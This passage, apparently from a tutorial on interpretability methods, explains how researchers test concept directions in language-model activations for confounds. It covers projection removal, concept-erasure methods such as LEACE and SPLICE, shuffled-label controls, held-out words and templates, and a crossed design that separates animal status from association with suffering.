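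Tuomi also analyzed the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" by guessing which properties it contained and building a separate contrast for each. The edibility axis was the average for foods such as steak and burger minus the average for objects such as rocks and chairs. The petness axis was the average for pets minus the average for the same objects. The temperature axis came from phrases like "hot soup" and "cold soup". At layer 20, the projections of the difference onto these axes were +21 for edibility, −20 for petness and +15 for temperature.

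To test which axes mattered for the model's predictions, Tuomi then moved the activation for "cold dog" towards "hot dog" along one or more axes and measured food words' share of the total probability given to food and animal words.

| Change to "cold dog" | Food share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| More edible | 0.03 |
| Less like a pet | 0.01 |
| Hotter | 0.00 |
| More edible and less like a pet | 0.98 |
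| The whole difference | 1.00 |

Temperature was a large part of the difference but had no effect on the prediction. Edibility and petness each had almost no effect alone, but together they had almost the full effect. Tuomi attributes this to food having to be both edible and unlike a pet. The figures also fit a simpler account, in which each axis adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of food. If the log-odds start at −12, edibility adds 8.5 and petness adds 7.4, the food share is 0.03 with edibility alone, 0.01 with petness alone and 0.98 with both. The starting share is about six in a million, which rounds to zero. Under either explanation, a researcher who tested the two axes one at a time would have dismissed both.

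The method can only find axes that someone thinks of building. The whole difference was about 68 units long at layer 20, so the three axes account for roughly a quarter to a third of its squared length. The rest hardly affected this prediction, but it would still affect the whole difference's cosine with another direction. The axes also aren't independent, as Tuomi reports a cosine of 0.37 between them. Edibility and petness would tend to overlap anyway because both subtract the same objects.

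### Building a direction for the suspected confound

To test whether sentiment explains a direction, a researcher can build a second direction from cheerful and gloomy texts and compare the two. A small independent project did this in 2026 for a direction meant to represent "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B, an open model. The researcher used 135 pairs of responses, mostly drafted by a language model, on topics such as fairness, privacy and empathy. The direction consisted of the weights of a logistic probe, with directions for length and sentiment subtracted.

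On separate texts, the direction's cosine was 0.000 with sentiment and 0.001 with length. The researcher had already removed both properties, so these figures show that the removal worked but not that the original contrast was free of sentiment. Scores on the direction could still follow sentiment, because scores on perpendicular directions can be correlated.

The researcher was more worried that the values direction might represent taking action, because in many of the pairs the better response did something constructive and the worse one did nothing. A direction built from neutral sentences about acting and not acting had a cosine of about 0.15 with the values direction. That is far above what a random direction would give, but it accounts for only about 2 percent of the values direction's squared length.

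The most convincing check used six new pairs in which both options were equally active. In one pair, for example, the options were to confront an issue and treat everyone with respect, or to confront it and humiliate everyone publicly. The kinder option scored higher in all six pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 64. The average gap was 0.72 times the gap in the original pairs, so up to about a quarter of the original separation could depend on something the new pairs lacked, such as a difference in how active the options were. But the new pairs still differed in sentiment.

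These checks apply only to the direction tested. The difference of means and Fisher's discriminant, computed from the same 135 pairs, had cosines of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the probe's weights. The researcher reported that all three directions had similar confounds, but if the confounds had differed, every check would have needed repeating for each direction.

The project also looked for confounds that nobody had listed by inviting the public to submit short texts that would move the model's activations as far as possible along the direction. Some strings of brackets and emoticons scored higher than phrases like "be kind and honest". When the researcher rebuilt the direction in two Llama models, only a third of the 30 highest-scoring texts kept the same sign in both, compared with 80 percent of the 30 lowest-scoring ones. So the high end of the scale seems to depend a lot on quirks of one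 model. Asking colleagues to find an absurd word that scores as "high-status" would be an easy test of an animal direction.

### Removing an axis

If a direction v contains a confound, and u is a direction of length one for that confound, the researcher can subtract the projection of v onto u:

v′ = v − (u · v)u

The result is perpendicular to u. Applying the same formula to activations removes the confound's axis from them.

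The more a confound overlaps with the target concept, the more of the target is lost when the confound is removed. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that if the model's directions for the two have a cosine of ρ, removing the confound leaves 1 − ρ² of the target's squared length. For example, if the target is (1, 0) and the confound is (0.6, 0.8), then ρ is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the confound from the target leaves (0.64, −0.48), whose squared length is 0.64.

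Other methods can remove the confound and leave the target untouched, but they stretch some activations. The last column of the table shows how small the largest stretch can be.

| Cosine between target and confound | Target's squared length left by ordinary removal | Largest stretch if the target is spared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.40 |
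| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |

If the two directions are exactly opposite, removing one also removes the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this in 30 small networks that represented two features in opposite directions. Removing one feature's direction reduced detection of that feature to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the error on the other feature.

Subtracting a confound can remove even more of the concept when the confound's direction is inaccurate. Suppose a model has perpendicular axes for status and suffering, and the contrast between high- and low-status animals is (2, −2). Subtracting the projection onto the true suffering axis, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0), which is pure status. But the researcher has to estimate that axis, perhaps by comparing words like "pig" and "hen" with words like "eagle". These words also differ in status, so the estimate might be (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting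 the projection onto this estimate leaves (0.32, 0.24), which has lost most of the status component and associates high status with more suffering instead of less. Estimating the suffering axis from a crossed list, with equal numbers of high- and low-status animals on each side, would avoid this.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured this side effect in language models. They scored words describing people on how strongly stereotypes link the word to men (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and how strongly the word itself states that the person is male (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to remove the stereotype from the model's last layer while keeping the stated gender. The table shows the factor by which each extra point on a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 3 8B, where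 1 means no effect.

| Method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SAL is the ordinary removal formula, with u pointing along the covariance between the activations and the stereotype score. LEACE removes the same information but changes the activations as little as possible. SPLICE, Holstege and colleagues' method, adds the condition that the covariance with the factual score must stay the same. All three removed the stereotype, but SAL also removed much of the effect of the fact. SPLICE did best, though in two Llama 2 models it distorted the effect of the fact, making it about one and a half times as large as before.

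Removing an axis may not remove the behaviour that goes with it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied cases in which steering towards one behaviour also produced another. The second behaviour still appeared at rates of up to 80 percent after its direction was subtracted from the steering vector at every layer. That direction was presumably one of several that could produce it.

A researcher can also remove unwanted differences without identifying each one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Because every emotion had the same topics, differences in topic should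 mostly have cancelled.

Even so, properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores. The researchers therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in its activations, and subtracted each emotion vector's projections onto them. With u₁, u₂ and so on for these components, the formula is

v′ = v − Σₖ (uₖ · v)uₖ

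This removes whatever varies most in neutral text, which probably includes format and subject matter. It does little to remove a confound that rarely appears in neutral text. If the sad stories often took place in hospitals and the neutral transcripts never did, the sadness vector would still partly represent hospitals. For the same reason, an animal status direction would probably keep most of any association with slaughter. The method can also remove part of the target concept if that concept lies along one of the neutral components.

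Sofroniew and colleagues report that the subtraction made the scores fluctuate less from one token to the next, and that their main findings held without it. They expect some confounds from the stories to remain. In a separate test of the wording, they gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. In the later layers, the score for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The two messages differ in one digit, so the vector must respond to what the dose means.

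### Shuffled labels, new words and new sentences

Shuffling the labels tests whether a result could come from an arbitrary division of the words. The researcher randomly reassigns the words to the two lists, recomputes the direction, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering with the real directions had a much larger effect than steering with directions from shuffled labels. But the test doesn't detect confounds. If high-status animals are bigger, the real labels also separate big animals from small ones, which shuffled labels don't, so a direction that captures only size could still pass.

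Testing a direction on new words can show whether it depends on the examples used to build it. When Wu and colleagues selected single neurons that responded to one concept, the concept's examples scored about six standard deviations above the others. On new examples the gap was about two, and some of the concepts did worse than the made-up concepts used as a baseline. Choosing the best of many neurons, layers or directions exaggerates the result, so the researcher should make these choices before looking at the new words. New words won't expose a confound if the researcher chooses them the same way as the old ones.

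Repeating the test with a second sentence template can show whether the text around the words affects the result. In one small experiment, a researcher used the latents of a sparse autoencoder to compare ten abstract words with ten concrete ones in Gemma 3 270M. The two lists first used different templates, such as "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and "One of the components of limestone is". The sets of latents that responded to the two lists had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.059. When both lists used the same template, the overlap rose to about 0.17 to 0.24, so the original templates had exaggerated the separation.

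Fifty-seven latents favoured the concrete words in at least four of the five templates. One of them appeared to respond to the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain. Changing the template couldn't have revealed this, because all five templates used the same words.

### A test of the animal-status contrast

Suppose a researcher finds that the direction from low- to high-status animals has a projection of −1.6 onto a compassion direction, and suspects that the animals' association with suffering is responsible. The main test is a list of animals that includes every combination of high or low status and strong or weak association with suffering. The list needs a single definition of status, so the examples here use prestige.

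| | Often mentioned with suffering | Rarely mentioned with suffering |
|---|---|---|
| High status | racehorse, elephant, whale, tiger | eagle, falcon, leopard, swan |
| Low status | pig, hen, donkey, rat | pigeon, seagull, squirrel, toad |

These words are guesses that need checking. The high-status animals are also mostly bigger than the low-status ones in the same column, so a real list would need some large, low-status animals, such as oxen.

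1. Ask people to rate animals for prestige, and count how often each name occurs near words such as "cruelty" and "slaughter". Choose 20 animals for each group, balancing size, pleasantness and number of tokens as far as possible. Set half of each group aside.
2. Put the other 40 animals into "Tell me about the ___." and record the activation at a token after the animal's name, in the layer that the compassion direction comes from.
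3. Project each group's average activation onto the compassion direction, with the direction scaled to length one.
4. Subtract the low-status average from the high-status average in each column. The mean of the two results is the status effect. The suffering effect is the corresponding calculation across the rows.
5. Shuffle the status labels within each column a thousand times and recompute the status effect each time. Shuffling across columns would mix up status and suffering again.
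6. Repeat everything with the animals set aside, and then with a second template such as "The article mentions the ___ once."

The next table shows four possible results, with invented projections. In all four, the high-status animals without suffering score 1.6 lower than the low-status animals with suffering, so a list with only those two groups would always give the original −1.6. In general, the difference between these two groups is the status effect minus the suffering effect.

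| Explanation | High, suffering | High, no suffering | Low, suffering | Low, no suffering | Status effect | Suffering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering only | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Status only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Both, separately | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only in combination | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case, the overlap with compassion has nothing to do with status, and the researcher should stop attributing it to status. In the second, suffering doesn't explain the overlap, but pleasantness, farming or closeness to the assistant persona still could. In the third, status and suffering each contribute independently. In the fourth, only low-status animals that suffer score high, so there is no general effect of status to report. The status and suffering effects are the same in the third and fourth cases,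 so the researcher also needs to publish all four averages to let readers distinguish them.

The number of animals limits how well the test can tell these cases apart. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, ten animals per group give the status effect a standard error of about 0.32, so an effect of −0.8 is two and a half standard errors from zero. With two animals per group, as in a list of only eight words, the standard error is 0.71 and the same effect could easily be due to chance. With so few words, there are also only 36 ways to assign the status labels within the columns, so shuffling can't give a p-value below about 0.03.

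The remaining checks narrow down what a nonzero status effect could mean.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The effect is no larger than with shuffled labels | The list gives no good evidence of an overlap, though a small one could exist |
| The effect disappears with the animals set aside | It probably came from a few particular animals |
| The effect disappears in the second template | It depends on the sentence, so a claim about status in general would be wrong |
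| The effect appears in all the tests | The model's activations for these two kinds of animal differ along the compassion direction, and suffering doesn't explain it |

Even the last result doesn't rule out the other explanations. To test pleasantness, the researcher can replace suffering with pleasantness in the crossed list and keep the same templates, layer and compassion direction. The new list needs low-status animals that people find pleasant, such as ducklings and hedgehogs, and high-status animals that people find unpleasant. The second kind is harder to think of, but sharks and vipers might work.
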